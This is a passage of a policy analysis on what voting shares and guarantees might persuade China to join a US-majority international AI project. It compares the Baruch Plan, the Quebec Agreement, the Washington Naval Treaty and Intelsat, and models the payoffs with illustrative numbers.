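
Gromyko's counterproposal reversed the order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that it would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The United States would have given up its bombs while the Soviet Union could still hide a programme. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, which is the commitment problem Fearon and Powell describe.

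Baruch's plan would have given the weaker side some physical protection by spreading the dangerous plants and stockpiles around the world. If the United States had broken its word, Moscow could have seized any on Soviet soil and, by Baruch's own estimate, had a bomb within about a year. But this protection would have begun only once the authority had built the plants, and the riskiest period came earlier. Under Forethought's design, China would have no data centres to seize.

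The Soviet Union also had a good outside option. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had supplied detailed information from the American project. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take the Soviet Union 20. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

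Better guarantees might not have changed Stalin's answer. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as following the talks closely but not necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they were determined to have a bomb, they would have refused any plan that stopped them from building one.

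### Britain and the Quebec Agreement, 1943

Britain started ahead of the United States. Its bomb project, Tube Alloys, began in 1941, a year before the Manhattan Project (International Churchill Society, 2023). When Roosevelt suggested in October 1941 that the two countries coordinate their work, Britain was slow to respond. By 1943 the Americans had spent far more and were restricting what they told the British, who were short of money and within range of German bombers. Britain would probably have got better terms if it had accepted when Roosevelt first asked.

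Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Britain let the American president set the terms on which it would share any industrial or commercial benefits after the war. A joint committee in Washington, with three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, would oversee the work. Scientists doing the same research in the two countries would share all their information, but sharing information about building and running large plants would require case-by-case arrangements. In return, Britain got a veto on paper over American use of the bomb, because neither country would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.

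The promises continued for two years. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal history by Arneson, a US State Department official, describes what followed. Britain asked for help in building reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work at home during the war and was now entitled to the results. American officials also worried about putting plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack, and about having to register a new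 agreement with the UN during the talks on international control.

Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act barred exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it barred the supply of bomb material to any foreign government. It made an exception for treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved later, but only Roosevelt and Churchill had approved the Quebec Agreement. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Senate had not seen the agreement, and McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if it had. McMahon may have been being polite. But a secret promise is easier to break, and records from the UK Parliament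 show that the British government published the agreement only in 1954.

Britain still had some leverage, because the Americans needed uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. British stocks grew well beyond what Britain needed, while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened talks in late 1947, and the two countries and Canada reached a new arrangement in January 1948. Arneson writes that the United States then consistently received most of the available ore, while Britain got an exchange of information in nine fields. The arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain also lost its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. Attlee had complained that the Americans cooperated readily only where they benefited, and the new arrangement largely fit that complaint.

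The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It could do this fairly quickly because British scientists had brought home what they learned at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Congress allowed some secret data to go to other nations in *Public Law 235* (1951), but close cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Being a junior partner therefore left Britain better placed if the Americans broke their promises, and building a bomb later won it a better partnership. China would learn much less from buying access to models over the internet.

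### Japan and the battleship ratio, 1922

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, three-fifths as much. The ratio for aircraft carriers was the same.

Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70% the size of America's, which it regarded as the minimum for defeating the Americans, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. They therefore thought Japan could win at 70%, when the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of its own, but expected it to lose at 60%, when the American fleet would be 1.67 times the size.

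Japan accepted the lower naval ratio in return for a freeze on military bases, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same freeze on Taiwan and several of its smaller island groups. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would therefore have had to operate thousands of miles from its nearest major base. The freeze covered British possessions only east of 110 degrees longitude, so Britain was still free to build its base at Singapore.

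Japan was unlikely to do better by refusing. Its navy already took about a third of the government's budget, and American shipyards could easily outbuild Japanese ones. Japanese negotiators could not bluff, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew that Japan would settle for 60% if it had to. A weaker side usually gets only its minimum when the leader knows what that minimum is.

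The terms protected Japan in several ways. Japan could see for itself whether the Americans and British scrapped ships and abandoned construction as required, and they couldn't easily hide a new fortress in the Philippines. Japan kept a navy under its own command. The treaty capped the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so Japan could go on building them. Any party, including Japan, could end the treaty at the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand.

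In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain. In the note to Washington, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Hirosi Saito called for an end to the "ratio system" and said Japan could not accept the treaty's continuation. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. It wanted a common upper limit for all navies, according to *No Ratios*, a newspaper report from that November in Papers Past. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied that his country stood for equality in security rather than equality in armaments (*Full Security*, Papers Past).

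Equal navies would have given Japan a large military advantage, because the United States had to defend two oceans and Britain an empire, so Japan had more than wounded pride at stake. Saito even said that Japan would scrap half its navy in exchange for a common limit, as Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reported, but the United States would have had to scrap more. If half the treaty tonnage of Japan's battleships had become the common limit, Japan would have scrapped 157,500 tons and the United States 367,500, or 70% of its allowance.

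The Japanese government that left the treaty also had different aims from the one that signed it. The ratio had been unpopular with much of the navy and nationalists from the beginning. In 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi after he accepted a further naval treaty, and in 1931 the army seized Manchuria. Less than a year after the treaty expired, Japan began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built.

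### Western Europe and the satellite system, 1964

Intelsat is the most important case for judging Forethought's joint AI project, which is modelled on it. Intelsat's founding treaty, which appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave members votes in proportion to their financial shares. Forethought puts the original American share at 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0%, and only that figure fits the other rules. New members could take at most 17% in total, which would reduce a 61.0% share to about 50.6%. A 60.1% share would have fallen to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

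Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 points in addition to the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. The Western European members had 30.5 points and could block any of the fourteen by voting together. In the system's early phases, however, the requirement for those four matters fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that many, so even a united Europe could only delay these decisions for two months. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

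The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realised that their technology wasn't good enough, and they had no rockets that could launch such satellites. So they negotiated together for the best terms available. The United States also wanted their cooperation, because a global telephone system was of little use unless other countries built ground stations and allowed it to operate.

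The Europeans' most valuable guarantee was a promise to renegotiate. The treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, then a conference, with the aim of replacing the original terms by January 1970. Everyone expected the American technological lead to have shrunk by then, which would put the Europeans in a stronger position. The American negotiators accepted this in exchange for early control and tried to make the temporary terms last as long as possible. Members could also leave with three months' notice after paying what they owed. They could use inventions from the project's contracts without paying royalties, and their companies would win contracts roughly in proportion to the members' shares if their bids matched others on quality, price and speed.

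The permanent agreement came three years late, in February 1973, and the original terms stayed in force until then. But the United States did give up its majority. Forethought reports that the new terms capped the US share at 40% and moved management from the American company COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition lasting until 1979. The new treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), also created an assembly in which each government had one vote and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority. China joined under these terms in 1977.

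The United States could still apply pressure outside the treaty because it controlled the rockets. It agreed to launch the French-German satellite Symphonie only if the satellite did not compete commercially with Intelsat. That experience strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, and even the most satisfied junior members eventually decided they needed a capability of their own. The European rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

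The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. Other governments could apply to join, but newcomers would have had to share a reserved 17%, and the Soviet part would have been very small because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. In 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival, Intersputnik, whose *Establishment Agreement* describes it as an open international organisation. Each member had one vote, as members of China's WAICO do now. But the founding agreement, published in East Germany's *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 1 1972 Seite 121* (1972), left launches to members that had the facilities, which in practice meant the Soviet Union. Intersputnik stayed much smaller than Intelsat.

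### What the answers have in common

| | Soviet Union, 1946 | Britain, 1943 | Japan, 1922 | Western Europe, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Inspection and an end to its bomb programme before the US gave up its bombs | A lesser part in the US bomb project | 60% of US and British battleship tonnage | 30.5% of the votes, against 61% for the US |
| Outside option | Good: a bomb within a few years | Poor during the war | Poor: the US could outbuild it | Poor: no suitable rockets |
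| Main guarantee | Stages written into a charter | Secret promises by US leaders | Frozen Pacific bases and its own fleet | Renegotiation and an easy exit |
| Answer | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| How it ended | Tested a bomb in 1949 | Congress cut it off in 1946; tested a bomb in 1952 | Gave notice in 1934 | US share capped at 40% from 1973 |

In these four cases, the three states that saw no good alternative accepted, and the one that expected to succeed alone refused. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the answer depends largely on the value of staying out. The value of membership also matters. The Soviet Union had only a weak satellite system of its own, Intersputnik, but it stayed out of Intelsat because a tiny share in a network it hardly needed was worth little and the United States was its main rival.

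The same cases can be separated equally well by whether the junior side could reverse its decision, as it could under all three accepted offers. Britain had suspended its own project for the length of a war, Japan still had a fleet and a date on which it could leave, and the Europeans could withdraw within months. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up bomb-building permanently. Forethought's terms for China fall in between, since the arrangements are temporary but could last until 2045. None of the three accepted deals lasted that long on its original terms. Britain's collapsed after three years, the Europeans replaced theirs after nine, and Japan gave notice after twelve.

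The cases also suggest which guarantees are reliable. British ministers had the most generous promises, and these failed first, because American leaders had made them without the agreement of Congress or their own successors. Japan could check for itself whether the Americans were fortifying Guam. Europe's renegotiation came late, but it probably happened because the treaty had set a deadline and the United States still needed its partners. The British case is the most relevant to China, since Congress would have just as much power over a joint AI project.

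### How much four cases can show

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the outside option and the possibility of going back predict the same answer in all four. Hindsight also distorts judgments of the outside option. The Soviet alternative looks excellent now because the bomb took only four years, but an analyst who trusted Groves's estimate in 1946 would have called it poor and predicted that Stalin would accept.

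Britain and Western Europe also relied on the United States as an ally against a common enemy. They had less to fear from an American lead than China would, and more to lose from a quarrel. Of the two remaining countries, which were rivals, Japan accepted junior status and the Soviet Union refused it. Even Japan is a doubtful rival, since it was still formally allied with Britain when it signed. The Soviet Union in 1946 resembles China most closely, because it was a rival with a serious programme and a reasonable hope of catching up. But Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever he was offered, and nobody knows whether the same is true of Xi and frontier AI.

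Differences between AI and these earlier technologies could lead China to a different answer. The Europeans accepted a minority share partly because they expected the gap to narrow, which made a later renegotiation valuable. If a lead in AI kept growing instead, the junior member would have less bargaining power in later talks. Cheating could also be harder to detect, because model weights are easy to hide, whereas battleships were easy to count and took so long to build that a cheat could gain little before the others noticed.

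Finally, famous cases are a biased sample, because historians write more about broken promises and arms races than about deals that held. Most governments accepted a lower nuclear rank than the five states that already had the bomb under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme and joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Including such cases in the table would make junior status look more durable, although few of those governments were trying to catch up with the leader and many relied on its protection.

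## Voting weights and guarantees that could make membership acceptable

In the worked example, China would have to be 70% confident that the other members will keep their promises to accept Forethought's terms. Concessions can lower that threshold. Votes do so mostly by making membership worth more while everyone keeps their promises. Chips and model weights held by China leave it with more if another member breaks a promise. Switches that can stop the project reduce what the leader could gain by cheating.

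### A veto for China

Major decisions in the project need two-thirds of the votes, so China could block them alone with more than a third. Under Forethought's proposal, China could buy at most 23%. Even if it also received the whole 10% reserved for countries in good standing, it would have 33%, just under a third. One split that would give China a veto is 52% for the United States, 34% for China and 14% for everyone else. China's share of a trillion-dollar training run would then cost about $340 billion. The United States would keep its majority on ordinary business, but it could no longer pass major decisions with only its allies' support. China's extra shares would come from the allies and poorer countries.

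A simpler option would be to leave the shares alone and raise the threshold from two-thirds to 80%. China could then block measures with its 23%, much as the United States blocks changes in the IMF with 16.5%. If we group the voters into the same four blocs as before and leave out the founders' separate vote, the United States and China would each have 37.5% of the voting power on major decisions, compared with 60% and 20% under the two-thirds rule. But measures would be harder to pass. Of the 16 possible combinations of yes votes, six pass a measure under the two-thirds rule and only three under the 80% rule, because America's allies and the countries in good standing could also block a measure together.

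The two governments could instead agree on a short list of decisions that need both governments' consent, whatever their shares. Forethought's list of major decisions would be a poor starting point for China because it leaves out lowering the limit on members' own training. China would want that on the list, along with cutting off a member's models or chips, moving the project's data centres, and amending the treaty. A veto over these would probably matter more to Beijing than a veto over which company builds the AI.

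A veto's value to China also depends on what happens when the two governments disagree. It protects China if Chinese access continues until both agree to end it. But if nobody receives a new model until both agree, China can delay American access without being able to get the model itself.

Deadlock would be most dangerous when a model misbehaved. If stopping a training run required both governments' approval, either could keep a dangerous run going. If either could stop a run alone but restarting it required both, a quarrel over Taiwan could freeze the project for months. Intelsat lowered the number of votes it needed after 60 days, but this let the United States bypass a united Europe, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept the same rule. A compromise might let either government order a 60-day stop alone but require the support of three other members to extend it.

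If a veto on the right list of decisions raises the value of membership to China from 35 to 40, the confidence China needs that the United States will keep the treaty falls from 70% to 60%. A veto does little more than this, because an American government prepared to break the treaty would also ignore the voting rules, and membership would still be worth only 5 to China.

### Votes that change over time

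Intelsat tied votes to members' use of the satellites, with a guaranteed minimum for the United States. The way use was measured made a large difference. Forethought notes that the count included American domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the US share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

In an AI project, China could be guaranteed, say, 23% of the votes and earn more by contributing. Votes based on use might not favour China, despite its population of 1.4 billion, because members can only use as much AI as they have the computing power to run, and the leader would control most of that. Votes based on contributions of electricity or chips would suit China better, since the power stations and factories would still be in China if the project collapsed. Washington would prefer China to contribute cash for the same reason.

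Any increase in China's voting share would have to happen automatically, by a formula in the treaty. China has waited five years before for Congress to approve an increase in its IMF votes that the American government had agreed to. And since China would gain a veto once its share passed one-third, the leader would have a reason to dispute the formula each time China got close.

A fixed date for renegotiation suited the Europeans in Intelsat, but if China closed its frontier programme, it would expect to be further behind when the talks came. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows. The draft treaty schedules the talks within five years of AGI or by 2045, and the American advantage could be at its greatest then.

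China would do better with a first term of two years, after which the limit on its own training would end unless both sides renewed it. Its engineers would still know how to build a frontier model by then. If the shorter limit raised China's payoff after a betrayal from 5 to 12, China would need to be 61% confident that the United States would not betray it. The United States would lose the long monopoly that was supposed to give the project time to slow down, and it would have to renegotiate every two years with a partner that was free to leave.

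### Keys, switches and chips

Forethought's divided key to the model weights protects the founders against an American seizure. China could have the same protection if nobody could rebuild the key without China's half. Existing cryptographic methods make it possible to give China one half and divide the other among the nine founders so that any six could rebuild that half. China could then lock everyone out of the model, either deliberately or by losing its half.

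However, the key protects only a stored copy. A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the company training the model works with them for months before there is a finished file to encrypt. Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips have a mode that keeps the weights encrypted outside the processor. This helps against a dishonest administrator, but a government that owns the building can take the machine apart. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with similar protection by tapping the connection between processor and memory.

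A shut-off switch must also work if Washington tries to disable it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes one in which several countries each use a cryptographic key to send regular signed messages to American data centres. The data centres run only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries hold keys and the minimum is four messages, six countries have to stop sending them to shut the data centres down. Washington gains nothing by blocking the messages, because that would stop the data centres too.

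Bostrom doesn't want any single foreign country to be able to halt an American project. The same system could give one country that power if some held more keys than others. With 12 keys and at least ten messages needed to keep the machines running, China could stop the project alone if it held three keys, and so could any three countries that held one each. The United States would risk losing the use of its best AI in any serious dispute with Beijing, and a broken cable would look the same as a protest. China's threat to stop the machines might not be believed, since doing so would also cut off its own users.

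An owner with a good laboratory could probably remove any switch that exists today, but it would take time, and the other members might notice. A switch mostly gives them this delay, which makes betrayal less attractive but does not prevent it.

Keeping some of the project's chips in China would give Beijing a guarantee that doesn't depend on cryptography. Bostrom lists seizing data centres as a last resort for governments whose rights the United States has ignored. If the project owned most of the world's advanced chips and kept 23% of them in China, the other members would have a little over three times as much computing power on their territory as China. The United States alone now has about 16 times as much as China. To allow this, Washington would have to waive its export controls and accept that China might seize the chips as soon as they arrived.

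The United States would probably ask for a way to disable the chips remotely, which would make them worthless as a guarantee. Beijing is already alert to this risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Seized chips would also become outdated, because the United States would not supply the next generation.

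A right to leave with a copy of the current model would be the easiest guarantee to carry out, since it takes only a file transfer. Neither Forethought nor Bostrom proposes it. China would want the copy held at home, or by a neutral state that would release it once inspectors confirmed a breach. It would want a new copy every few months, because a year-old model would be far behind. If the copy left China with 20 after a betrayal, China would need only 40% confidence that the deal would be honoured to join. Washington would object that China could leave without having been wronged and use the copy to restart its own programme from the American frontier. A neutral state might also hesitate to release the copy if Washington pressed it to wait.

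| Guarantee | Main effect for China | What works today |
|---|---|---|
| Divided key to the weights | Makes betrayal harder | Dividing the key works, but a determined host could copy the weights while the model is running |
| Shut-off switches | Make betrayal slower and costlier | Ordinary software can do this, but no switch is known to resist the owner of the building |
| Chips in China | Leave China with more after a betrayal | Works, but US export rules forbid it for the best chips |
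| Leaving with a copy | Leaves China with more after a betrayal | Works, but the copy soon falls behind |

The two that work best today are also the two that Washington could never take back.

### Paying China before it stops training

The United States could also supply chips or lift export controls before China stopped its own training runs. How much this helps depends on whether China has to join to get the benefit. Suppose the chips are worth 5 to China. If it gets them whether or not it joins, membership is worth 40, betrayal 10 and staying out 31, so China still needs to be 70% confident that it won't be betrayed. If it gets them only by joining, staying out is still worth 26 and the confidence it needs falls to 53%. An unconditional gift might improve relations, but it raises the value of staying out by as much as the value of joining.

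Conditions create another problem, because China could take the chips and then leave. Dividing the exchange into small steps reduces what either side can lose. The two governments already trade concessions in matched amounts. Their new Board of Trade is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times. The steps for AI might go in the following order, with each side moving only after the other has finished the previous step.

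| Step | United States | China | Cost if the other side quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its largest training runs and suspends the rule on rented chips for six months | Declares its largest training runs and data centres | Some secrecy for both; six months of rented chips for the US |
| 2 | Ships a quarter of the promised chips | Trains nothing larger than its largest model so far, and admits inspectors | A quarter of the chips, or a few months of progress |
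| 3 | Gets the treaty through Congress and ships another quarter | Submits its large runs to the project for approval | Another quarter of the chips, or some delay to Chinese labs |
| 4 | Hands over a copy of the current model and China's keys to the switch, and ships a third quarter | Stops its own frontier runs for two years | The model, or up to two years of Chinese progress |
| 5 | Ships the rest, then a share of each new generation | Renews the stop every two years | One generation of chips, or two more years |

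Congress approves the arrangement before China stops anything, because Britain's experience after 1945 showed that a president's promise is unreliable without congressional approval. Step 4 is still the most dangerous for both sides, and smaller steps can't remove all the danger. A programme cut by half may no longer be at the frontier, and the United States can't hand over half of a model. The arrangement could also break down near the end. If the Americans expected to reach AGI within months, they would have little reason to send China another generation of chips.

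The two sides would also disagree about what China should receive for accepting junior status. Chips become outdated, so if China depended on American deliveries, it would have to keep meeting American conditions to get new ones. Chipmaking machines would let China supply itself, so Beijing would value them more and Washington would be very reluctant to provide them. Beijing might also value the chips at less than their full worth, since in 2026 it told Chinese companies to hold off buying H200s.

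Beijing wants the controls to stop spreading. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that ending the spiral of new controls is "very important for China". China could also withhold minerals during the early steps. As of November 2026, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was suspended but not lifted, and the suspension was due to expire that month.

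It isn't clear that any American president could deliver chips as part of such a deal. NDTV links the latest curbs to divisions inside the administration, and Trump has only two years left in office. The Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also cites analysts who expect shifting politics in Washington to test the détente. China would therefore have good reason to count only the chips it had already received.

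### A lab of equals

The concessions described so far all leave China as the smaller member, but the merged lab that Goldstein and Salib propose would not. It would train one base model and then adjust it into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. They expect ideas to leak between the two countries' researchers and count this as an advantage, since the aim is for both countries to advance together.

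They also want the two countries to split the computing power for running the models about equally. If the United States has 16 units to China's one, an equal split gives each 8.5, and the United States hands over nearly half of what it has. It would give up much less if the split covered only the merged lab's own chips, but American companies would then keep their other data centres, and the equality would be mostly nominal.

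Equal membership would be far better for China than a minority share. If it is worth 50 to China and staying out is worth 26, China needs to be only 47% confident that its partners will keep the agreement, even if a betrayal would leave it with 5. If China has its own version of the model and half of the chips on its own territory, a betrayal might leave it with 20, and the confidence it needs falls to 20%. Mao refused an equal share in a fleet because he expected the Soviet side to run it, so China would probably insist on having the chips at home.

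Goldstein and Salib rely on the merged lab being so good that no secret national project could beat it, but Bostrom doubts that any international project feasible today would be big enough to have a commanding lead. Without one, the project would need a ban on training elsewhere, which brings back the inspections that China dislikes. Bostrom also thinks an international lab might be slow, and that theft would be hard to prevent with staff from many countries. Goldstein and Salib don't mind leaks between the two partners, but leaks to anyone else would still matter. Each government might also suspect the other of planting hidden behaviour in the base model, which both versions would inherit. Researchers can't yet rule that out by inspecting a model.

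The greatest obstacle is that the leader has to give up its lead. In the earlier example, the United States could secure 55 by racing but only 50 from an equal split, so it would refuse the split even though racing wastes 19 of the 100. It would accept if it thought racing carried an extra 10% chance of a disaster that left it with nothing, because racing would then be worth only 49.5. Goldstein and Salib hope for a similar effect. They argue that a joint lab would have less reason to neglect safety, and that peace would require only "giving up a shot at ruling the world".

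American leaders seem to value that shot highly. Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Someone who believes this and expects to win sees an equal split as giving away half the prize. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that rushing AI regulations into law would lose the race to China. Some people in the industry are more open to working with China. Elon Musk called the same month for American and Chinese labs to cooperate, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*. But cooperation can mean much less than a merger, and the experts in the article thought even a sweeping AI deal between Trump and Xi unlikely.

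### Shares in American companies

Bostrom's open global investment model avoids the question of rank by letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in private companies that build AGI under government rules. Rivals of the United States could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The present system is roughly similar, since foreigners can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet. Bostrom would add firmer promises that Washington will not nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign owners to sell. He thinks investors would trust ordinary property law more than an untested treaty, and that rich and powerful shareholders would resist a seizure. He would also put some of the data centres abroad, so that a seizure couldn't capture everything.

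A 20% stake might come with few votes. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the other two classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, or to founders. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, China could own 20% of the company in one-vote shares and have under 2% of the votes.

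Joining would be much easier for China to accept because it would keep its own labs and could lose only its money. If the shares cost 3 in the units of the example, and were worth 8 if Washington respected them and nothing if it didn't, buying would make sense if China were at least 38% confident that Washington would respect them. But because China would keep its labs, the United States would get little in return. Bostrom accepts that a rival such as China might run its own AGI project even if it held a large stake and trusted the Americans to respect it, because Washington could still refuse to sell it the most capable AI. He says that share ownership is "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals stop, though it might reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts.

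American law would also get in the way. A government committee can block foreigners from buying control of a sensitive company, and sometimes a large minority stake, and officials can restrict foreign owners' votes and access to information. Congress would have to relax these powers for the country it worries about most. Bostrom doesn't claim great confidence in the model, and says he wants it worked out so people can compare it with the alternatives. In this comparison, the model works well for giving China some of the profits but poorly for getting it to stop training.

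### What China has asked for

No Chinese official or scholar is known to have said what share of the votes or which guarantees would persuade China to join a US-majority project. The experts in China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) don't name terms either, but they want the United States to be more open and to cooperate with developing countries, among which they include China. They also want it to lead international cooperation on AI security, so they don't object to American leadership there.

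The closest thing to a stated Chinese preference is a guess by Bostrom, an outsider. He suggests that China might close its own AGI programme for a project run by governments but refuse to do so for an American company, even if China could invest as an equal. He considers both outcomes remote. If he is right, China would probably prefer a treaty with guarantees to a large block of shares, even if the shares paid better.

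### Three packages

The table below tests three packages against the participation condition. It includes the American side because China gains nothing from a package that Washington would refuse. All the numbers are illustrative. As before, China's outside option is worth 26 and the American one 55, and the two countries share 100 if the project works. The votes-only package gives China a veto on the right list of decisions. The control-only package leaves China with 23% of the votes but adds chips in China, keys to the switch and a regularly updated copy of the model. The full package combines the two and adds advance payments worth 4, which China receives only if it takes the agreed steps.

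| Package | China, if promises hold | China, if the US breaks them | Confidence China needs | US, if promises hold | US, if China breaks them | Confidence the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's terms | 35 | 5 | 70% | 65 | 52 | 23% |
| Votes only | 40 | 5 | 60% | 60 | 52 | 38% |
| Control only | 35 | 18 | 47% | 65 | 48 | 41% |
| Votes, control and advance payment | 44 | 22 | 18% | 56 | 46 | 90% |

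If China were 50% confident in American promises, it would refuse the votes-only package and accept the control-only one, even though control adds nothing to what China gets when both countries keep the deal. Control is also better for the United States if it means to keep its word, since its share stays at 65. Control leaves the United States worse off than votes would only if one of the two countries breaks the deal.

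The ranking changes if China is more hopeful about catching up. With a 40% chance of parity, its outside option is worth 32, and it needs 77% confidence to accept votes alone and 82% to accept control alone. Control protects China against betrayal, but that protection can't make up for a membership worth little more than staying out. At a 50% chance of parity, control alone is never enough, and even the full package needs 59% confidence. If China expected the gap to widen, its outside option might be worth only 12. It would then accept control alone even if it was certain that Washington would cheat, because a betrayal would leave it with 18.

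In the main case, every package still requires trust. Even under the full package, a betrayal leaves China with 22, which is 4 less than if it had never joined. Closing that gap would require more chips in China or a smaller Chinese shutdown, and either would make China a stronger rival if the deal failed.

The United States would find the full package hard to accept for a similar reason. Its share falls to 56, one point more than it expects from racing, and could drop to 46 if China left with the chips and the model. To accept, Washington would have to be 90% sure that China would stay. That figure falls if American leaders think racing is dangerous. With an extra 10% chance that any race ends in disaster, racing is worth 49.5 to the United States and it would get about 41 if China left, so it would need to be only 55% sure. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy",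 according to CBS News, although by November he wanted moderate safety rules.
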